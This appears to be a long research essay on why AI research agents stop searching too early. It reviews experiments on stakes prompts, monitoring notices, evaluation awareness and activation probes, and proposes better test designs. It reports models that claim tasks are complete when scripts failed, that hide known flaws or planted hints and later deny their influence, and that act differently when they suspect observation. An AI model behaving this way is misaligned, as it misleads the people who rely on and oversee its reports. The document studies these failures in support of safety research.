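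Penalizing each search call can change when an agent stops without making it respond to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues told agents with the broken search tool that they would lose 0.05 points for each call and earn 1 for a correct answer. The smaller models still waited for the last permitted action. Claude Haiku 4.5 now answered almost every question, regardless of what its searches had returned. Such agents may lack, among other things, an estimate of their chances of success. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that giving agents well-calibrated starting probabilities was key to getting them to weigh uncertainty against the penalty for exploring.

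Training can also improve the decision. Fine-tuning three of the models in the consultation study cut the points they lost through poor choices by 59% to 87% on new questions, although it also made their choices less consistent across conditions where asking had the same expected score. A model can therefore fail to respond to stakes because training hasn't yet taught it the skill, rather than because it has a habit of avoiding work.

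### Wording a fair test

Stating the stakes also adds text, which can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the stakes. In the consultation study, five of the seven models asked more often, by up to 23 points, when told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, at no cost. In a smaller test, adding a table of expected scores to the exam questions lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points in the original setting. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect, so most of the drop came from the table's content.

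Even equivalent descriptions of a risk can produce different advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) expressed the same probability as a chance of gain or a chance of loss in 240 high-stakes scenarios. Across seven models, this changed the category of the recommendation in 32.4% of matched prompt groups, and the effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs. More information may not remove this effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open a limited number of information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The gap between gain and loss wording rarely fell within 10 percentage points. A stakes experiment could use the same set-up and count the cards each model opens.

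A fair test of a research agent would compare versions that are plausible and equally long. These invented examples have 14 words each:

| Version | Sentence added to the question |
|---|---|
| High stakes | This goes into a printed leaflet for patients, and we can't correct it afterwards. |
| Low stakes | This goes into a draft leaflet for discussion, and we can correct it afterwards. |
| Neutral | This goes into a document with numbered pages, and we use British spelling throughout. |

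The sentences that state the stakes don't include a request for care, because that would make the experiment another test of telling the agent to be thorough. They also leave out dramatic claims, because a user who writes that thousands will die if a date is wrong doesn't sound like an ordinary user, and a model may treat the request as a test.

If the agent checks more and answers better under the high-stakes sentence than under the neutral one, it was capable of deeper checking that it didn't do by default. If the high-stakes and low-stakes sentences increase checking equally, the agent is probably reacting to any mention of consequences. If the only change is that it checks less under the low-stakes sentence, it adjusts its effort to the stakes but may already treat an ordinary question as important. If nothing changes, the result shows little, because the agent may be unable to search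 further, may not have used the stakes to decide how much to check, or may have had no useful checks left.

The experimenter also has to count refusals, since an agent can respond to high stakes by declining to answer, as Sonnet 5 often did. In an invented example, an agent normally gets 60 of 100 questions right. Under high stakes it declines 30, including 25 it would have got wrong. It is now right on 55 of the 70 questions it answers, so its accuracy appears to rise from 60% to 79% even though it did no extra searching.

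## Comparing monitored and unmonitored runs

An experimenter can keep the stakes the same and vary whether the agent is told that someone will see how it did its research. Users usually read only the finished report, not the searches behind it. If training rewarded reports for looking successful, as Greenblatt suspects, an agent may have learned to skip checks that don't show in the report.

If the agent searches more deeply and answers better when it expects someone to read its log, then it could have checked further in the default run, and its effort depends partly on this expectation. Simply telling the agent to be thorough can show that it is able to check further, but not that its effort depends on whether it expects to be observed.

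### Three versions of the same run

The comparison needs three versions of the prompt. One says that someone is observing the session, one says that nobody is, and one doesn't mention observation. The last two differ. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) studied how three small models explain rare tool failures, using prompts that never mentioned an observer. Mao argues that this silence isn't the same as a promise of privacy. A person who is told that nobody is watching can doubt it, because the statement may be false or part of a test, and that doubt could make the person more candid or more guarded.

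Mao also claims that the models' context contained no concept of an observer. That is true of the prompts, but a question's style may still suggest to a model that it is part of a test. The silent version therefore shows how the agent behaves under its default assumptions, which is also the behavior users get.

If research depth rises only when the prompt says someone is observing, the assistant's default run resembles unobserved work. If depth falls only when the prompt promises privacy, the assistant was probably already working as though someone might look, and its shallow default needs another explanation. If both prompts increase depth, the assistant may be treating any mention of observation as a sign of a test.

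Announcing a reviewer may also change what the agent thinks the user wants. A user who says that a reviewer will read every search seems to be asking for many searches. Adding a condition in which the agent is told that the reviewer will check the log only for software faults would help separate this effect from the effect of being observed.

### A monitoring notice and a planted hint

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether a monitoring notice makes models more open about what they have noticed. In the main experiment, 11 models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam. Each question included a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like software tags marking the answer as verified, while others attributed it to a user who was usually correct. The baseline prompt asked the model to think step by step. The monitoring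 version also told the model that its reasoning was "being monitored and logged for research purposes" and asked it to make sure its written reasoning was accurate.

Models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 baseline trials (20.7%) and 417 of 1,911 monitored trials (21.8%). The difference of 1.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from about −1.4 to +3.8 points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

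The average may hide differences between models, though. Claude Opus 4 mentioned the hint in 7.0% of baseline trials and 15.0% of monitored ones, while Grok 4's rate fell from 21.4% to 18.4%. Each model had at most about 200 trials per condition, and Mehta didn't pair the questions across conditions, so these differences are hard to interpret.

Mehta also tried stronger notices in 1,100 further trials. The strongest combined several messages, including a safety researcher's review, better ratings for transparency and a warning that hidden influences would be flagged. Models mentioned the hint in 39.5% of trials with this notice, compared with 33.2% with the simple notice. With 220 trials for each wording, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.17). Promising better ratings also adds an incentive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being observed.

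After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In the baseline condition, the models confirmed having seen the hint in 99.4% of cases but had mentioned it in only 20.7%. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. If that is right, a research agent might also notice a problem with a source and not report it.

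But the follow-up came in the same conversation, so the model could reread the exam question. A "yes" may show only that the model can find a hint when asked. The question may also encourage that answer, as Mehta acknowledges. In a separate test, models told to check for hints reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none.

Mehta also classified 317 trials as cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied it in the follow-up. This complicates the conclusion, because it fits with the 99.4% only if the model, in most of those trials, admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had influenced its answer.

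The experiment measured what models reported and didn't count their searches or checks. In a smaller test, accuracy was 43.6% without the monitoring notice and 44.1% with it. Mehta didn't test a version that promised privacy. The monitoring notice also included a request for accurate reasoning, so even a clear effect could have come from either the monitoring or the request.

### Changing who is said to be watching

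Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, included a promise of privacy, but all five versions of their prompt mentioned observation, so they had no silent runs. They ran 100 debates on whether AI has consciousness, 20 for each version. In each debate, four agents running on GPT-5.2 exchanged messages over ten rounds.

They measured how much vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) rose between the first round and the last. They also measured message length.

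| What the notice said | Rise in vocabulary variety | Mean message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Unnamed observers are monitoring | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the audience but aren't monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Vocabulary differed significantly overall (p = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between monitoring by university researchers and the audience that wasn't monitoring. The closest comparison to a monitored and an unmonitored run is between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, and that gap of 4.3 points was not significant. The audience notice clearly lengthened the messages, but only by about 3%.

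Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report running four of the versions a second time and getting average vocabulary rises within half a point of the first run. With 20 debates per version and this much variation between debates, independent runs would usually differ by one or two points, so the close match adds less confidence than it seems to.

Monitored agents used more numbered lists and headings in their messages, while agents that had been promised privacy wrote more flowing prose. Both groups argued for the same positions at a similar technical level. The experiment therefore measured the agents' writing style, and a wider vocabulary or a longer message doesn't show that an agent did more research.

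Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, also found a change in style without a clear change in results. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model without tools, exact-answer problems such as converting numbers between bases. One prompt said that the model's reasoning would be reviewed and asked for steps, while the other asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. The model's reasoning was 1,100 to 1,300 characters longer with the first prompt. Across 24 runs per condition, the model gave one fewer correct answer with that prompt at medium reasoning effort and two more at high effort. The prompts asked for different amounts of writing, so the extra length can't be attributed to observation.

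### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have counted searches, sources opened or claims verified while changing only the prompt's wording about observation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closest to measuring effort spent finding information. In its game, an agent can pay to learn a hidden fact that would protect another agent from an unsafe choice, then post an anonymous warning. In the standard version, GPT-5.6 Sol paid to check every time, Claude Opus 4.8 90% of the time, and Fable 5 only 27% of the time.

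Some models will therefore give something up to run a check that mainly helps someone else, even when the warning is anonymous. A side experiment named the model that posted each warning, but getting credit for a warning is different from having someone monitor how much checking the model did.

A direct test would give the same agent the same questions, changing only one sentence of the prompt. The observed version could include the sentence "A reviewer will read the log of this session, including every search you make." The private version could instead include "Nobody will ever read the log of this session, including any search you make." The silent version needs a sentence of the same length, 14 words, on another subject, such as "The session uses the metric system for units and shows all dates in full." None of the three sentences includes a request to be careful. A repeat of the silent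 version would serve as a control run.

The experimenter can keep the promise of privacy by using software to count the searches and pages opened, and by having graders score the final reports without seeing the logs. The graders shouldn't know which version produced each report, so the experimenter should first remove any mention of a reviewer from the reports.

To measure research depth, the experimenter could borrow from *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), which records whether the paper an agent needs appears in its search results and whether the agent tries to open it. For the report itself, *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes measuring the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source and whether the cited sources support the claims.

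Comparing runs by search count alone could be misleading. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, one search policy led to 27.4% more searches than another across 540 questions, and to attempts to open the needed paper on 199 questions instead of 191. But both policies produced 133 correct answers, because 60 questions changed from wrong to right and 60 changed from right to wrong.

Those figures also help set the sample size. Suppose that about 22% of questions change outcome between two versions, as they did there. McNemar's test would need roughly 700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy at the 5% significance level, or about 170 for a 10-point change. Changes in depth may be easier to detect. If the difference in searches between two runs on the same question had a standard deviation of 6 (an invented figure), about 280 questions would suffice to detect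 an average increase of one search. With 700 questions, the three versions and the control would take 2,800 runs.

### Whether the agent believes the notice

This design assumes that the agent believes the prompt about whether it is being observed. An agent that recognises a benchmark question may disbelieve the promise of privacy and treat both the observed and the private version as tests. The agent would then have the same expectations in both versions, despite the different wording.

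*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that evaluation awareness can improve a model's behaviour, because the model expects a test, or worsen it, because the model thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A research agent might check more carefully to pass, or skip checks because it thinks nobody will rely on the answer.

Transcripts often don't show whether a model suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a simple classifier to look for signs of a test in the internal activations of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best-performing layer, the classifier ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random user request more than 70% of the time. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the classifier's score for a question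 hardly predicted whether the response would show awareness. The test questions differed from the user requests in subject and style, so the classifier may have picked up some of those differences. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise treat stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work that found a model's stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on its behaviour. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to reduce this awareness made the model more likely, in some cases, to take harmful actions in test scenarios. None of this work measured research depth, so we don't know how much evaluation awareness would distort the comparison.

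An experimenter could reduce the problem by using real users' questions without exam-style formatting. They could also ask the agent, in a separate batch of runs, how likely it is that someone will read the log. If its estimates are the same under both notices, the notices probably didn't change its expectations.

### Why a null result would settle little

If the agent's research is equally shallow in all three versions, it may have a habit of stopping early whoever is watching, which training could produce by penalising long runs in every setting. Alternatively, the agent may be unable to think of another useful check, so being watched wouldn't help. It may also disbelieve the notices and expect the same scrutiny each time.

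The agent may also believe the notice but not infer that being observed is a reason to check more. In an experiment from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports under different audit rules. Under a rule that gave the truthful report the higher expected payoff, they overwhelmingly chose it when the prompt listed the payoffs, but much less often when the prompt only described the rule. A notice that someone will read the log gives the agent even less information, since it doesn't specify what the reviewer will do.

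The experimenter can make inability a less likely explanation by comparing the three versions only on questions the agent has shown it can answer. To find these, the experimenter would first run the agent with and without a plain instruction to be thorough, then keep the questions it gets wrong by default but repeatedly answers correctly after deeper checking. If announcing an observer still made no difference on these questions, inability would be a poor explanation. However, the agent might have the same habit whether or not it is observed, might not believe the announcement, or might not see why observation matters.

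Judging by GPT-5.4's gain from the generic instruction in *DRNoise*, this selection might leave only about 16 suitable questions from a similar set of 100.

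## Probing what the model already knows

A model may stop researching early because it already remembers an answer and needs only a little evidence to support it. It may also stop even when it has some indication that its work is incomplete. These cases are distinct because a model can remember the right answer without having checked it, or recognise that a job is unfinished without knowing how to finish it.

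An experimenter can find out what a model remembers by switching off its search tool. Experimenters have tested whether a model recognises a gap in its work by asking it afterwards, watching when it chooses to search, and examining its internal activations.

### Answering with search switched off

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave six search agents a closed-book test, with questions from four benchmarks and no tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62.0% of the questions in a Chinese version. The average across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark was 38.9%.

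These scores are higher than a user would see, because each model had four attempts at every question and needed only one correct answer. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports MiniMax's 44.5% without mentioning this. MiniMax's average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from about 11%, if it got each of those questions right only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time.

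The closed-book prompt also told the models to commit to their best answer and guess when uncertain. That suits a test of what a model can produce from memory, but the score then includes answers the model might not otherwise have offered. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model saw the question in training, because it may have combined several facts it knew.

Two models with similar scores can depend on search to very different degrees. With tools, MiniMax reached 73.0% on BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 69.8%, again with four attempts. Without tools, MiniMax scored 44.5% and DeepSeek scored 20.4%. Part of that difference may arise because Fan and colleagues turned off DeepSeek's thinking in the test without tools but did not control MiniMax's.

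A closed-book test is therefore a useful first step in any experiment on shallow research. If an agent answers after two searches, the experimenter can check whether it gave the same answer in the closed-book test, without searching. Without this check, a change in accuracy might come from questions the agent never needed to research.

### Searching after the evidence is gone

Fan and colleagues next kept the search tool but removed the documents that supported the right answers. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with its own document library. Each document has a label showing whether it helps answer the question. The agents could find only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

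All six models did worse than they had with no search tool at all:

| Model | No search tool | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

The average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. Fan and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results lead agents to abandon correct answers they could have given from memory. They think a robust agent would discount such results and keep its plausible answer.

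The instructions may explain some of the drop. The closed-book prompt told the models to guess, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed the search prompt and found no support might have declined to give an answer it could have guessed. Declining counts as a failure in the scores, just as a confident wrong answer does, but it would be better for a user. The hard negatives also make the drop harder to interpret, because they may mislead an agent more than a search that returns nothing would.

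A fairer comparison would use the same instruction about guessing in both conditions and count wrong answers separately from missing ones. It would also include a search tool that returns no results. If accuracy stayed high with the empty tool and fell only with the hard negatives, misleading documents would be the cause. If it fell in both cases, having to search would itself be making the agents less willing or able to use what they remember.

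### When searching only confirms a guess

Fan and colleagues traced the key information in each of the agents' search queries to where it first appeared. In every model they examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. That share passed 60% later in the runs. After a failed search, the agents often just reworded the query.

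The agents also made little use of good evidence when they found it. The researchers counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. This happened for 24.7% to 32.2% of supporting-document retrievals, depending on the model.

A query that comes from the model's own reasoning can be a good one. People also research by forming a hypothesis and testing it, and a model may infer a name from documents that never mention it. The problem arises when the test is too easy. An agent that remembers a possible answer can search for it together with one clue from the question, find a page that mentions both, and cite that page. Its log then contains a query, a source and a citation, like the log of a thorough run, but the agent hasn't checked the other clues or considered rival answers.

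A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such a search can add. Suppose the remembered answer has a 40% chance of being right. If it is right, the search finds a supporting page 90% of the time. If it is wrong, the search still finds one 60% of the time, because the model chose an answer that fits several of the clues. After finding a supporting page, the probability that the answer is right is

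$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.50$$

A stricter check, which a wrong answer would pass only 10% of the time, would raise the probability to 0.86. Each check may take only one search. Confirming a remembered answer is shallow research if a wrong answer would probably have passed the same checks.

### Questions too recent to remember

Fan's group then wrote 335 new questions that models probably couldn't answer from memory. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the group built the set. The facts came from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and the group left out well-known events. One question asks when a flaw in an email marketing tool occurred. The answer is 2020, but to identify the right flaw the agent has to compare its severity score with that of another flaw disclosed in 2026.

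Three people tried each question, and the group dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Other reviewers checked that the answer was right and unique, and that older pages couldn't replace the recent evidence.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, this time averaged over four attempts. Fan and colleagues say scores fell roughly 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but their detailed results show falls of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6. DeepSeek v3.2, which fell the least, had the lowest score of the seven open models on BrowseComp and the second highest on the new questions.

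The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. The models may therefore score lower on the new questions because they can't rely on memory. The search service could also explain the lower scores, since all the agents used the same one and it may cover recent, obscure pages less well than older ones.

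The change in ranking is weaker evidence. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new set was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. With only 11 models, chance could easily produce that difference.

The agents also usually searched for longer on the new questions. On BrowseComp, they finished a large cluster of questions within very few turns, and that cluster mostly disappeared on the new ones. Since the agents often kept searching when they had no answer to start from, a fixed limit on how long they can search can't explain their short BrowseComp runs. But the longer runs succeeded less often, so the extra searching doesn't show that the agents could have solved the questions they missed on BrowseComp.

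A second benchmark gives similar results. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) contains 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, which a team of three AI agents wrote from fresh web pages. Even frontier models scored below 11% without tools and below 50% with them.

### Asking the model afterwards

Closed-book tests don't measure whether a model knows that its work is incomplete. The easiest way to investigate this is to ask the model. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post describes several cases in which Claude left a problem out of its report but named it immediately when he asked.

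In one case, Greenblatt had AIs build a dataset of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The questions in the first version accidentally included the result of an intermediate step, which defeated the dataset's purpose. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

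In another, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt later found that the machines didn't work and asked about them, the model knew the script had failed. A third model was merging several solutions to a problem, one of which cheated to get a better score. The model told him this when he asked, after he had already wasted time on the merged version.

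These cases support different conclusions. The script's errors were in the model's context before it wrote its report, so it had the information it needed. With the dataset, the model may have noticed the flaw only when the question prompted it to look again. In that case, it could find the flaw but hadn't recognised it when it presented the sample. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the models' failure to point out flaws comes from their motives and how much from limited ability.

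He is also cautious about the models' explanations of their behaviour. When he questioned Opus 4.5 about the time constraints it had invented, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He thinks the model probably can't observe its own workings well enough for its answer to be much better evidence than another AI's reading of the same transcript.

A model may also admit to a problem only because the question suggests one. Greenblatt found that asking the model to look for issues sometimes made it assume there was one. In one case, it repeatedly asked him where the problem was, although none existed. The models in Mehta's planted-hint study likewise often reported hints that weren't there.

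A better test would ask the same neutral question about finished and unfinished work, such as "Which of the instructions have you completed?" As an invented example, suppose a model reports a gap in 90% of unfinished runs. If it also reports one in 70% of finished runs, its reports are weak evidence that work is unfinished. If it reports one in only 5% of finished runs, the model can tell finished work from unfinished work, at least when asked.

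The experimenter could save a copy of the run just before the agent answers and put the question to the copy, leaving the original run unaffected. This would show whether the model could identify the gaps when it stopped. The experimenter could also give the transcript to a new instance of the model. If the new instance found the gaps equally well, the copy's answers would show only that the gaps were visible in the transcript.

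### Choosing when to search

A model's behaviour can give evidence of what it recognises without anyone asking it a leading question. *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study for a training method, in which four Qwen3 models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters were given difficult science questions. For each question, the model could answer directly or enter an exploration state and search for missing knowledge. All four models chose to explore more often on questions they went on to answer wrongly than on those they answered correctly, by 27 to 36 percentage points.

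Ye and colleagues interpret this as a useful but imperfect awareness of the models' own limits. To illustrate a gap of that size, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and explores on 60% of those and 30% of the others. It would explore on 45 questions and get 30 of them wrong. Its choices would be much better than random, but it would still not explore on 20 of the 50 questions it got wrong, where it had most reason to.

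The result has two other possible explanations. Hard questions may cause both more exploration and more errors, so the models might be responding to signs of difficulty that any reader could see. Exploration could also have caused some of the errors. The evidence-removal test appears to show that unhelpful documents can turn a right answer wrong. If so, a model could have answered some of the questions it missed if it hadn't explored. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter could measure the model's accuracy on each question with exploration switched off, then check whether it chooses to explore on the questions it usually missed.

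In a second part of the study, Ye's group tested whether the models could identify abilities they lacked. When a model explored and still got the answer wrong, it had to name the missing ability. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, made its own diagnosis from several of the model's attempts and the correct solution. The researchers counted the cases where the two diagnoses agreed as potential gains. Fixing all of them would raise accuracy by an average of 14.3 points. That is an upper limit, since a model that correctly names a gap may still be unable to fill it.

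Training made searching more useful. With an ordinary search tool, Qwen3-8B averaged 52.8% over six subjects, only 1.4 points more than without one. A version trained to use search reached 57.7%. But the training included thousands of examples from stronger models, so it may have taught new skills as well as changing when the model searches.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. This list is called the hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, without relying on the model's outputs or actions.

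Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, used probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem before it had begun to reason. They ran four open models on competition problems and labelled each problem by whether the model eventually got it right. They recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the question, then trained linear classifiers on these states. One of the classifiers, logistic regression, estimates the chance of success as

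$$P(\text{solved} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to match the labels. The group trained on 80% of the problems and tested on the other 20%, with equal numbers of solved and unsolved problems, so guessing would be right half the time. Separate test problems are essential because when each hidden state has more numbers than there are training problems, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are randomly shuffled.

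On the test problems, the probes were right 96.7% to 98.9% of the time. But the four competitions together contain only about 120 problems and differ in difficulty, so a probe could do fairly well by identifying which competition a problem came from. Zhang, Fu and colleagues checked this with two other classifiers. One, given only each problem's source, was right 63.4% to 66.7% of the time. The other, which used surface features such as length and the amount of notation, was right 55.6% to 71.6% of the time. Both did much worse than the probes, so the hidden states clearly contained more information than a problem's source or these surface features.

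The probes did worse when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. Their accuracy was 89.3% to 96.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions, and 70.1% to 89.0% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Probes trained on the expert questions and applied to two mathematics benchmarks flagged 90.5% to 100% of the questions the models failed. This measure ignores false alarms, so a probe that flagged every question would score 100%.

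The group acknowledges that the probes may partly detect how hard a question is. Detecting difficulty would help predict failure, but it isn't the same as a model having information about its own limits. One way to separate the two would be to compare two models that score similarly but fail on different questions. If the first model's hidden states predicted its own failures better than the second model's failures, they would contain information specific to the first model.

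The models did not act on the information the probes found. By default, they never declined a problem they would fail, and most of their failed attempts ran until they hit the token limit. Prompting them to admit when a problem was beyond them did not change this. The group then had software read the probe and, when it predicted failure, force the response to begin by saying that the problem was beyond the model's capability. With this software, the models declined 96.9% to 98.9% of the problems they would have failed. But the software decided when to decline, so the result doesn't show that the models' own judgement had improved.

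### Continuing beyond their ability

Models that never decline a problem might also be unable to predict that they will fail. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour consistent with this explanation. Its main task, Countdown, asks a model to combine several numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers made the puzzles harder by increasing how many numbers the model had to combine, from three to eight.

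As the puzzles got harder, the five models made many more mistakes but hardly ever refused to answer. Guan and colleagues describe the default refusal rate as zero at every level, except for DeepSeek-V3.2, where it was below 1%. However, their later training results show default refusal rates of 13.9% for Qwen3-8B and 7.9% for Qwen3-14B on the same type of puzzle, so the rates are clearly low, but it is too strong to say that models never refuse by default.

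Permission to refuse helped only partly. On the hardest puzzles, more than 80% of the futile attempts continued even after an explicit prompt to admit ignorance. The group examined Qwen3-32B more closely, counting a puzzle as beyond the model's ability if the model solved it in at most half of its attempts. The model refused all such puzzles on the easiest level but only about 30% on the hardest. It also began to refuse about 10% of the puzzles it could usually solve. If it had judged its limits accurately, it should have become more willing to refuse where it failed most.

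The models sometimes presented an answer as a solution even though their own outputs contained evidence that it was wrong. In one run, a model labeled an expression final, correct and verified in a heading, then added that it still did not equal the target.

These results don't contradict the probe results, because refusals measure only a model's behavior, and its activations may still contain a prediction of failure. Refusing may also be a poor choice when a wrong answer carries no penalty, since every puzzle had a solution and an attempt might find it.

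Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to guess instead of refusing. Guan and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. An attempt with probability $p$ of success has an average reward of $2p - 1$, which is never less than the −1 for refusing. After this training, the share of Qwen3-8B's failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals rose from 65.5% to 99.0%.

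With a reward of 0 for refusing, refusing is better when $p$ is below one half. That change alone left the 8B model's figure at 99.0%, probably because the model refused too rarely to learn much from the reward. The group then also rewrote failed attempts as refusals and added them to the training data. The figure fell to 7.0%, and accuracy on the puzzles rose slightly, from 59.7% to 61.0%.

The model learned something more general about when to refuse than simply to refuse puzzles with many numbers. On Sudoku, which was not part of the training, the share of failures in which it gave a wrong answer also fell, from 89.4% to 43.0%, while accuracy hardly changed. We can't tell whether the training taught the model to recognise likely failure or to act on a signal it already had.

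### Testing whether the information affects stopping

A successful probe shows that the experimenter can extract information from a model, but the model may not use that information when it decides whether to stop researching. Even an assessment the agent states openly can have little effect on its behaviour, as in the broken-search experiment. To establish an effect, the experimenter has to change the internal signal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

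For a search agent, the probe would need to detect whether the evidence is sufficient. BrowseComp-Plus would be a convenient source of examples because its documents are labelled. The experimenter could create pairs of runs that are identical except that one includes the document that completes the evidence and the other has an irrelevant document of the same length in its place. The experimenter would record the hidden state just before the agent chooses between searching again and answering, then train a probe to tell the two versions apart. Both runs in a pair must go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the question.

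The next step is to intervene in new runs where the evidence is insufficient and the agent is about to stop. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards "insufficient", the experimenter replaces the hidden state with

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The agent then continues from the altered state. A control run adds a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance might stop the agent from finishing normally. The experimenter would count relevant searches and correct answers.

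| Can the probe detect missing evidence? | Effect of strengthening the signal | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More relevant searches than with a random direction | The signal can influence stopping, but was too weak or overruled in the default run |
| Yes | No more than with a random direction | The information is present, with no sign that it affects stopping |
| No | Cannot be tested | The agent may not register the gap, or a linear probe may be unable to find it |

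Adding a signal shows that it can change the decision. It doesn't prove that the agent normally relies on it, so the experimenter should also remove it from runs in which the agent would have continued:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

If the agent now stops early, its decision to continue depended on the signal. If its behavior doesn't change, the model may not use the signal, or it may hold the same information elsewhere in its activations.

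The method is feasible in principle, since Anthropic has already altered a model's activations to study evaluation awareness. But no published experiment appears to have done the same with a search agent's information about missing evidence. The closest 2026 studies, such as *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* and *From Evidence to Action*, compare the evidence agents have with what they say or do. Outside researchers can't run the full test on closed commercial models because it requires access to the activations. Seven of the models in *LiveBrowseComp* are open, but even the smallest of these has 230 billion parameters, which makes the experiment expensive.

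## When more effort does not produce better research

An agent that researches for longer and still gets the answer wrong may have reached a limit of its ability. Many developers offer an effort setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Raising it is the simplest way to get more work out of the same model, and several groups have measured the effect.

### Turning up the effort setting

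FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, ran models at different effort settings on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or checking a fact. *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reports that GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% at low effort to 48.1% at high effort, while its cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.39. Gemini 3 Flash lost 2 points and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 53.1% to 55.0%, at more than twice the cost.

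Each of the larger changes amounts to about two or three tasks, and the article gives no error margins. If a fifth of the tasks (a hypothetical figure) were answered correctly at one effort setting but not the other, the difference in scores would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. So the results can't establish that more effort harmed GPT-5 or helped Opus 4.6, though an improvement of ten points would probably have shown up.

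Mühlbacher thinks that when models have more room to reason, they second-guess good early findings and chase marginal sources. The article doesn't report how many searches the agents ran or how many pages they read, so at high effort they may have researched more or only thought longer about the same pages. FutureSearch chooses its product's settings partly for accuracy per dollar, which gives it a commercial interest in finding that low effort is enough.

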